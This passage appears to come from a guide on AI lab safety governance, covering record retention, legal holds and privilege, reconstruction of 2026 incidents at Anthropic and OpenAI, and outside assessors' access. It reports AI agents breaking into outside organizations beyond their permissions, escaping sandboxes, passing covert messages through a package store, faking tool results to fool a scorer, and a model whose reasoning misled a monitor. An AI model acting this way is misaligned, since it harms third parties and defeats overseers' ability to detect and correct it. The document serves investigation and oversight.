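| Decision record, evidence file and dissent | Ten years after the company stops using the model | Council secretary | They take up little space and explain everything else |
| All transcripts from tests behind a decision, including discarded runs | Ten years after release, or after the decision if there was no release | Archive team | Regulators may ask for samples, and a summary can't replace them |
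| Prompts, scaffold, grader and environment image | As long as the transcripts they produced | Archive team | Nobody can repeat a test without them |
| Exploratory test transcripts | Three years | Archive team | Later models may reveal a pattern, but few decisions depend on these tests |
| Reviewed checkpoints | Five years after the company stops using the model; the hash for as long as the decision record | Security | Investigators may need to rerun the model, but every copy is a target for thieves |
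| Other training checkpoints | 90 days after the training run's final review | Training team | They are large and rarely useful, unless an incident involves them |
| Monitor alerts and the related transcripts | Five years after the case closes | Security | Repeated small violations may form a pattern |
| Internal agent activity without alerts | 18 months | Security | A gap like Anthropic's could go unnoticed for most of a year |
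| Hash chain and access logs | As long as the longest-lived record they cover | Custodian outside the research department | Without them, readers can't check the other files |

Automatic deletion should follow the retention schedule, but only after the legal department confirms that no lawsuit or investigation requires the material. The archive should then keep a record of what was deleted, under which rule and who approved it. Otherwise an outsider won't be able to tell routine deletion from a cover-up.

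### Legal holds and lost evidence

A legal hold suspends the retention schedule for records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. A lab should impose one as soon as litigation is foreseeable, without waiting for court papers. A credible report that its model has broken into another company's systems would often be enough.

To place a hold, the legal department names the event, the records and the people who hold them, and tells those people to stop deleting. Engineers must also stop automatic deletion, because telling people to stop doesn't turn it off. In the safest design, the deletion program checks a central list of holds before it removes anything. The hold should cover messages and personal notebooks as well as the official archive, and last until a lawyer releases it in writing.

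If a company carelessly loses electronic evidence that it cannot replace, and the loss harms the other side in a lawsuit, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can instruct the jury about the loss or even decide the whole case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can also be a crime.

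Google's experience in a lawsuit by Epic Games is a warning for labs that discuss test results in chat. Google let employees decide whether to save chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence and, in December 2023, told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt its case. Epic won, though the chats were only one part of the evidence.

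Legal duties to preserve records can also conflict with privacy promises. In May 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. A lab that keeps test records separate from customer data can more easily limit a legal hold to the relevant files.

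### Keeping facts separate from legal advice

A council needs attorney-client privilege so that its legal member can say frankly that a release might break the law. But the company can misuse the privilege by sending test results through lawyers, marking every page "privileged" and later refusing to show outsiders what the council knew.

In American law, attorney-client privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Model K's failure in 60 runs doesn't become privileged because the tester reports it to a lawyer. Adding a lawyer to a meeting doesn't make the whole discussion privileged either, because courts look at its purpose. Federal courts differ on whether legal advice must be the main purpose or only a significant one.

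A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Capital One relied on this rule to withhold a report that its lawyers commissioned from the security firm Mandiant after a data breach in 2019. A court ordered the bank to hand the report over in 2020, finding that it would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. A safety council's routine reviews would probably be unprotected too, since the company needs them whether or not anyone sues.

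The council should keep two sets of documents from the start. The secretary writes the decision record, which includes the test results, safeguards, conditions, vote and dissent. The legal member puts any advice in a separate memo with its own access list. The secretary can note in the decision record that "the council received legal advice on its reporting duties on 12 May" without describing the advice.

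A dissent should stay in the factual record even if it is embarrassing. If the security member writes that the model may have held back during a test, that is a technical judgment, and lawyers should not move it into a privileged memo. If a member mixes technical and legal concerns, the secretary can ask for a separate statement on each. The legal member should give advice in a separate part of the meeting, so that the minutes don't mix it with questions about the evidence.

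This separation also protects the legal advice. Showing a privileged memo to an outside auditor can end the privilege, and the lab may then have to give the memo to people suing it. If the memo is separate, the lab can give the auditor the complete factual record without that risk. EU courts don't extend privilege to in-house lawyers in competition investigations, and it is not yet clear whether the AI Office will take the same approach when it asks for a lab's records.

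## Using stored evidence to reconstruct incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used stored records to work out what their models had done weeks or months earlier. Anthropic discovered break-ins that neither it nor the victims it reached had noticed. OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out an attack that Hugging Face had just announced. Gaps in both companies' records limited what they could conclude.

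### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, to see whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Staff soon found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, staff had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. Six runs had led to break-ins at three organizations, and four of those runs involved the same organization.

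In each case the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew about the error. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence of them had been stored for about three months.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organizations at first, and neither had detected the activity. They might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not kept the transcripts.

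Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident in an assessment on 9 September, and *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the assessment the next day.

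Anthropic probably made the mistake when choosing which transcripts to search. The company describes the 141,006 runs as those in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Any run left out of that group would have been missed, however good the later review was. A list of actual connections from the network gateway would have been a safer starting point, since the tests' prompts wrongly described them as offline. Having to prepare the evidence for somebody else also helped, because it made staff check whether the collection was complete.

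### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagent logs.

The first stage of the scan searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

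A two-stage search saves a lot of work, but it finds an incident only if both stages catch it, so improving the second stage cannot recover incidents that the first stage missed. If the first stage flags 95% of real incidents and the second identifies 90% of those, the search finds about 86% overall.

The four known incidents provide only a rough check on the scan. A scan that found 47% of all incidents would have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47^4), so by the 95% standard used for Model K, the actual scan's success rate could be that low. The four are also an easy test, because they all came from evaluations by the same partner and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider scan.

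"No other cases" therefore has several limits:

- It covers incidents of similar or worse severity, so there may be less serious ones.
- It covers only the transcripts in the scan. Anthropic included "many" non-cyber evaluations, which may not mean all of them, and no scan can find a run that nobody recorded.
- The first stage needs some visible sign of internet access. A model could reach an outside system through an internal service without any outside address appearing in its transcript.
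- The second stage depends on Claude's judgment of other Claude models. Anthropic later tested a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and this monitor missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was a simulation. The scan did find that incident, but it could have a similar weakness in other cases.

Reading a random sample of discarded transcripts by hand can reveal a common mistake in the first-stage filter, but it can't rule out a few rare incidents. Suppose staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded and find no incidents. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is then 0.1%, which still allows for about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. To show that there were fewer than ten, staff would have to read about 141 million.

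A better test is for a separate team to plant altered copies of known incidents, with different names, addresses and wording, before the scan starts. If the team plants 60 copies and the scan finds them all, the lower bound on the scan's success rate for incidents of that kind is about 95%. The team should also invent some cases that don't resemble past incidents.

Anthropic's result is strong evidence that it did not have hundreds of similar incidents, but much weaker evidence that it did not have a fifth incident of an unfamiliar kind.

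### What the transcripts changed

The stored transcripts also led Anthropic to correct its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning about the evidence, and a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

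Some of the new evidence came from restarting the models at chosen points in the stored transcripts, sometimes after changing the information they were given. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model had stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When staff restarted the model, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

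A transcript records what a model did once. Investigators also need the saved model to estimate how often it would do the same thing.

Even so, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training. It had also not yet studied the January incident as deeply as the other three.

### What earlier deletion would have destroyed

Finding these incidents depended on how long Anthropic kept its transcripts. It dates the fourth incident to January and its discovery to August, so that transcript was 182 to 242 days old when staff found it. The April transcripts were 85 to 114 days old on 24 July. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had automatically deleted transcripts at a fixed age and had no other copies.

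| Deletion after | April incidents, found by 24 July | January incident, found in August |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Gone | Gone |
| 90 days | Gone if they happened before 25 April | Gone |
| 180 days | Still there | Gone |
| 365 days | Still there | Still there |

A 180-day deletion rule would have destroyed the January transcript, possibly as little as two days before Anthropic found it. If the incident happened on or after 25 January, the transcript would still have existed during the July search, but because of the mistake in that search, Anthropic would have missed its only chance to find it.

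A 365-day retention rule would have kept all the transcripts long enough for staff to find them, but the January transcript would expire in January 2027. Outside investigators might still need it then, and a lawsuit might only be starting, so the lab would have to place a legal hold on it as soon as staff found the incident.

### The Hugging Face timeline

OpenAI started with more obvious evidence, because its security tools raised alerts and Hugging Face announced a break-in. The hard part was recognizing that these events were connected. OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages, to leave messages for one another and later to reach the internet.

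OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* were both published on 26 August 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The timeline combines the two accounts, with dates in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
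| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to the package store, the first known case. |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cyber evaluation and advise that they do not need to stop it. |
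| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable. Responders find signs of the break-in, take the store offline and preserve its storage. |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt store online. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
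| 19 July | A new alert comes in at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, gave OpenAI its best chance to stop the agents early. The on-call responders saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that stopping the run "was not required". OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

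OpenAI does not name the responders or explain their advice. They may have thought the test environment was still secure, or lacked the authority to stop the run. A few lines written on 27 June would help an investigator tell which. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

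OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection by comparing records. The agents had stored files in an outside account, and OpenAI preserved the contents before removing them. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. In its investigation, it had seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Either company alone would have had more trouble identifying the source.

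OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement twice. On 29 July, it said it was working with outside advisers and with METR and Redwood, and on 26 August, it added a link to its findings.

### Which records survived

METR received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that OpenAI had made on 20 July. METR pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1.2 million relevant entries in the copy.

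Much less evidence is available from before the rebuild. According to METR, OpenAI attested that switching to a new store on 6 July wiped the cache and erased all messages on the earlier board. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old store's storage on 5 July. Both statements could be true if the new store started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one, but neither organization reports whether investigators recovered the old messages from that copy. OpenAI quotes a message from 12 May, so part of the earlier record survived, perhaps in the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

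METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no message board activity between 26 June and 6 July. The missing period includes the days after the responders decided not to stop the run, so METR had little evidence about what the agents did as a result. OpenAI assured METR that nothing critical to the incident was missing from this period.

The later transcripts also had gaps. They had start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent looked up the time, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Machine resets had erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity from after they found the message board, and some transcripts ended early.

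Two timelines can also disagree because they define an event differently. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that started the board had discovered about seven hours before METR's date that it could create folders in the store, and later used a folder name to ask other agents for help. OpenAI probably counted the first folder as the first message, and METR the first request for help.

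METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked tool results, apparently to test ways of fooling the evaluation's automatic scorer. All the fakes it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

These statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system logged it, and METR found no successful case of that either. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two organizations should be able to settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with logs from a recorder that the agents could not reach.

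### How METR checked for missing transcripts

OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to find the agents that wrote them. It found the agents for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the initial transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

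OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board during the period. Some of these were also in the first set. With the combined set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a particular agent. Only one message was untraced, which puts the 95% lower bound on the share of messages written by agents in the set at about 95%.

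METR learned from the larger set that agents had successfully faked tool results, and it could work out the order of events much more clearly. Searching for known signs of an attack is a quick way to start, but it mostly returns the kind of evidence investigators already expect. A broad selection rule, such as "every agent that used this service in these seven days", is more likely to reveal something new.

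METR began working with the larger set on 15 August. By then, even the newest transcripts, from 13 July, were 33 days old, so a 30-day deletion rule without a legal hold would have destroyed the entire set. Under a 90-day rule, the first sign of trouble, from 20 April, would have been deleted one day before OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

### What METR could not establish

METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. Agents had regained administrator access to the store on 19 July, the day before the copy was made. METR considered significant changes unlikely, because it had seen agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed.

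METR could not explain why many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Activity fell sharply afterwards. METR thinks that some outside process probably ended the runs. OpenAI should know whether a safeguard did this, and which one, or whether it was lucky that an unrelated fault stopped them. A log of every stopped job, with the person or program that stopped it, would show which explanation is correct.

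METR also could not run the internal research model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own researchers had no access either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented METR from restarting the model at different points, as Anthropic had done with its models. A lab could allow such tests in a sealed environment with no network connection, supervised by its security team.

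Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, including omitting a large amount of data from an early chart. METR saw no specific case of the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

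METR and OpenAI also agreed to limit the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its plans to fix the problems.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A lab that accepts OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on protecting the answers, while a lab that accepts METR's would have reason to also protect the scorer and remove impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

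### Replaying the attack through new monitors

Labs can also use stored transcripts to test new safeguards. In its August report, OpenAI claimed that its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today reported that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

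These figures depend on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to them. The 30-hour figure fits better with a second escape late on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and then used the package store to get past the network controls. If the replay measured from that second escape, that figure leaves out almost two days in which other agents already had internet access.

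A replay also favors the new system in several ways. The people who built it knew about the attack, so they could adjust it to recognize that behavior. Live agents might notice the monitor and change their approach, which recorded agents can't do. A replay of one incident doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on an ordinary day. It also can't show how staff would respond to an alert, and on 27 June responders received a real one and let the run continue.

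The September escape that led OpenAI to halt its training is better evidence that the monitors can detect incidents, because they flagged a new one within 15 minutes, while it was happening. A fairer replay would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, mixed with several weeks of normal activity. The lab would report both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

Anthropic ran similar tests on its three July incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A classifier for its coding products would have blocked two, and the monitor that reads the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case. These failures show the company which safeguards it should not rely on alone.

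### The UK AI Security Institute's transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which Anthropic had not done in its own tests.

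This kind of incident requires a different search. If a test permits internet access, a web address in the transcript doesn't indicate a problem, and a filter like Anthropic's first stage would flag nearly every run. The investigator has to compare each action with what the test allowed, so the archive must include the written permissions for each test.

Another limit of Anthropic's scan is that its four incidents do not include the institute's case, whose transcripts the company planned to assess separately. A lab's statement that it found no other cases may therefore leave out incidents that occurred when someone else tested its model. A lab should require outside testers to keep their transcripts for as long as it keeps its own, and to make them available after an incident.

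### Steps for investigating the next incident

The council should approve a procedure for reconstructing incidents before an incident occurs, because responders under pressure tend to repair the system first. The 2026 cases suggest six steps.

1. **Freeze.** Stop the affected runs, disconnect the systems and suspend automatic deletion. Don't rebuild or erase a machine until a second person has confirmed that a usable copy exists. If waiting would be dangerous, cut the machine's connections and leave its storage untouched.

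2. **Copy.** Save the transcripts, shared storage, network logs, alerts, staff messages and records of stopped jobs. Hash the copies and store them where neither the agents nor the administrators of the affected system can change them. Keep the exact model as well, under tight security. List anything already missing, with the time and cause of the loss if known.

3. **Search.** Write down which runs the search covers and how staff chose them. Start from records of actual connections, and compare the number of runs with the job scheduler's count. Use a second method that doesn't depend on the first, and add planted cases to measure how often each method succeeds.

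4. **Sample by hand.** People should read some transcripts that the search flagged, some that the AI reviewer cleared and some that the first filter discarded. They should also trace a random set of outside events, such as messages or connections, back to the transcripts, as METR did. If many of the events have no matching transcript, the collection is incomplete.

5. **Notify.** Tell affected organizations as soon as there is credible evidence, even if the investigation has just begun. Anthropic took three days after identifying its first three incidents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and the exchange helped both investigations. The legal member should check the reporting deadlines at the same time.

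6. **Report to the council.** Send a short first report within a day, covering what staff know, what they have not searched and which records they have lost. The council can then reopen any approval that relied on the failed safeguard. It should get a corrected report whenever the findings change, as they did for Anthropic in August and for METR after each visit.

OpenAI writes that its safety governance processes covered the investigation and the repairs, and describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't say when either body first learned about the agents' messages. A council's secretary should log when each report arrives, so a later investigator can tell whether the council ignored a warning or never received it.

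## Giving outsiders access to the record

A lab keeps most of its safety records private, but people outside the council can get access to some of them. The table lists six ways to get access and what usually happens with each, though a contract or law can change the terms.

| Route | What the outsider can see | Who can refuse | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report | Whatever the employee already has access to | The company can reject the report, but cannot stop a lawful report to a government agency | Often nothing, unless the company or the employee publishes it |
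| External reviewer | The models, papers and people listed in the agreement | The company, both before and after signing | A report without the details the company considers confidential |
| Auditor | Records needed to check the company against a stated rule | The company, unless a law requires the audit | Usually a summary or a redacted report |
| Regulator | Documents and answers that the law lets it demand | The company can object, and a court may have to decide | Little during an inquiry, more if the regulator sues |
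| Legislator | Replies to letters, or documents under a committee subpoena | The company can decline a letter but not easily a subpoena | Whatever the legislator or committee decides to release |
| Court | Documents and testimony relevant to a lawsuit | The company can object, and the judge rules | Filings and testimony that the judge does not seal |

Staff reports and outside reviews can begin before anything goes wrong, but the company sets most of the terms. Courts can compel a reluctant company to give evidence, usually after someone claims to have been harmed. For example, Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* revealed that OpenAI's board committee had requested two delays.

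### Staff reports

Employees can often spot a false statement in an evidence file sooner than any outsider. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must investigate each report promptly and document what it finds. The board receives quarterly updates that include reports the company could not substantiate, so directors can notice if managers keep dismissing a concern that several people have raised.

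If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, and it may choose to tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people who are unsure of the rules. A lab should log these questions too, because a cluster of them can show that a rule is unclear or that a team is ignoring it.

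Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. These readers can compare the public version with their own and object if the company has removed something important. The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200. They should include the people who ran the tests, since a reader from another department would have trouble noticing that a summary leaves out a bad result.

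OpenAI's staff can take concerns to a manager, human resources, compliance or legal, and since April 2024 they have also had an anonymous hotline. According to OpenAI, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations. Its Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. It also has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns, which is sensible because these may not involve misconduct.

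AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier company. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. But a good policy doesn't show whether people use it or whether anyone acts on what they report. Each year a lab could publish how many safety reports it received and substantiated, and how long the investigations took, without identifying anyone.

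### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far.

Anthropic would count its models as "highly capable" only if it concluded that they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress had sped up to about twice its earlier rate, probably because of automation. Williams and Freund therefore describe the conditions for independent review as narrow. In version 3.2, in April 2026, Anthropic added another route by allowing the Trust to request a review of any Risk Report, though the results may stay private.

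The Trust must also approve the reviewers. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work can't have family or romantic ties to anyone there. The policy warns against reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic.

Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could appear 37 days after the board receives the report, when the model may already be in use. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's, and may later require this.

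Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They also comment on whether the redactions are justified.

Outside reviewers have more limited access to evidence. Anthropic promises them the Risk Report and expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy gives them no right to read transcripts or test the model. A reviewer of Model K might therefore never learn that it gave up early in some runs.

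About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result. The company's list of policy updates through 26 May 2026 includes no findings from such a check.

The list does include a review that Anthropic did of its own first year under the policy. Published in October 2024, it found four shortfalls:

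- Staff completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- They changed the tests of how well a model could work alone without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best one.
- Tests in one subject were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

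Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. In three cases, it responded partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the testing interval from three months to six. This may have been the right choice, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But when a company finds it has missed a deadline and then extends it, someone independent should check whether the new deadline is still safe.

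Each Risk Report must also review earlier ones. Besides its decisions about internal models, Anthropic has to discuss any noteworthy change in its safeguards since the previous report, even a temporary one, and any safety goals it failed to meet. The people who made the original decisions may help judge them, so outside readers should compare the old report with the new one and ask about any safeguard that has disappeared without being mentioned in the review.

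### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab and can examine internal models, records and staff knowledge that published reports leave out. OpenAI tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

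The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. After they reported several vulnerabilities, OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, which is one drawback of a short visit. An agreement should let assessors return to check the fixes.

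On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. The new agreements bring some of that work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access |
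|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
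| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also planned a broader study of its monitors with METR, but the two had not yet agreed on the study's scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

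Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

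Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally. This gap is serious because an internal research model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceptive, the public might not learn of it until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so at least the directors could act on them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

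Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. METR and Redwood lacked this freedom in the summer, so the new terms are an improvement.

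Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI confirmed it in writing. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the outage, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

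This rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember, or know about only one of several monitors, and a published mistake could mislead readers and embarrass the engineer. But it gives the company the most control where its own records are weakest. A fairer version would set a deadline for each attestation and require a written reason for any refusal, with a copy to the board committee.

The assessors differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. Apollo has worked with the company before, which probably lets it start faster but gives it a relationship to protect. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A council could get valuable help from Goodfire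 without treating its work as an independent check.

### The September pledge

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that promise.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

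Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurances at OpenAI, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking safety claims. OpenAI also told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. It said that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

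Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that OpenAI controls too much of the investigation and can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Some of the controls the article criticizes have ordinary explanations. Any lab would want to vet a visitor who could see unreleased models, and a study of alignment tests needs different material from a study of a training run. But OpenAI could reject a tough assessor and call it a security decision, so it should have to explain each rejection to the board committee.

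Transluce's account of the pledge is more useful because it signed one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to understate its own access. It writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it agreed on with METR is narrower than METR's proposal.

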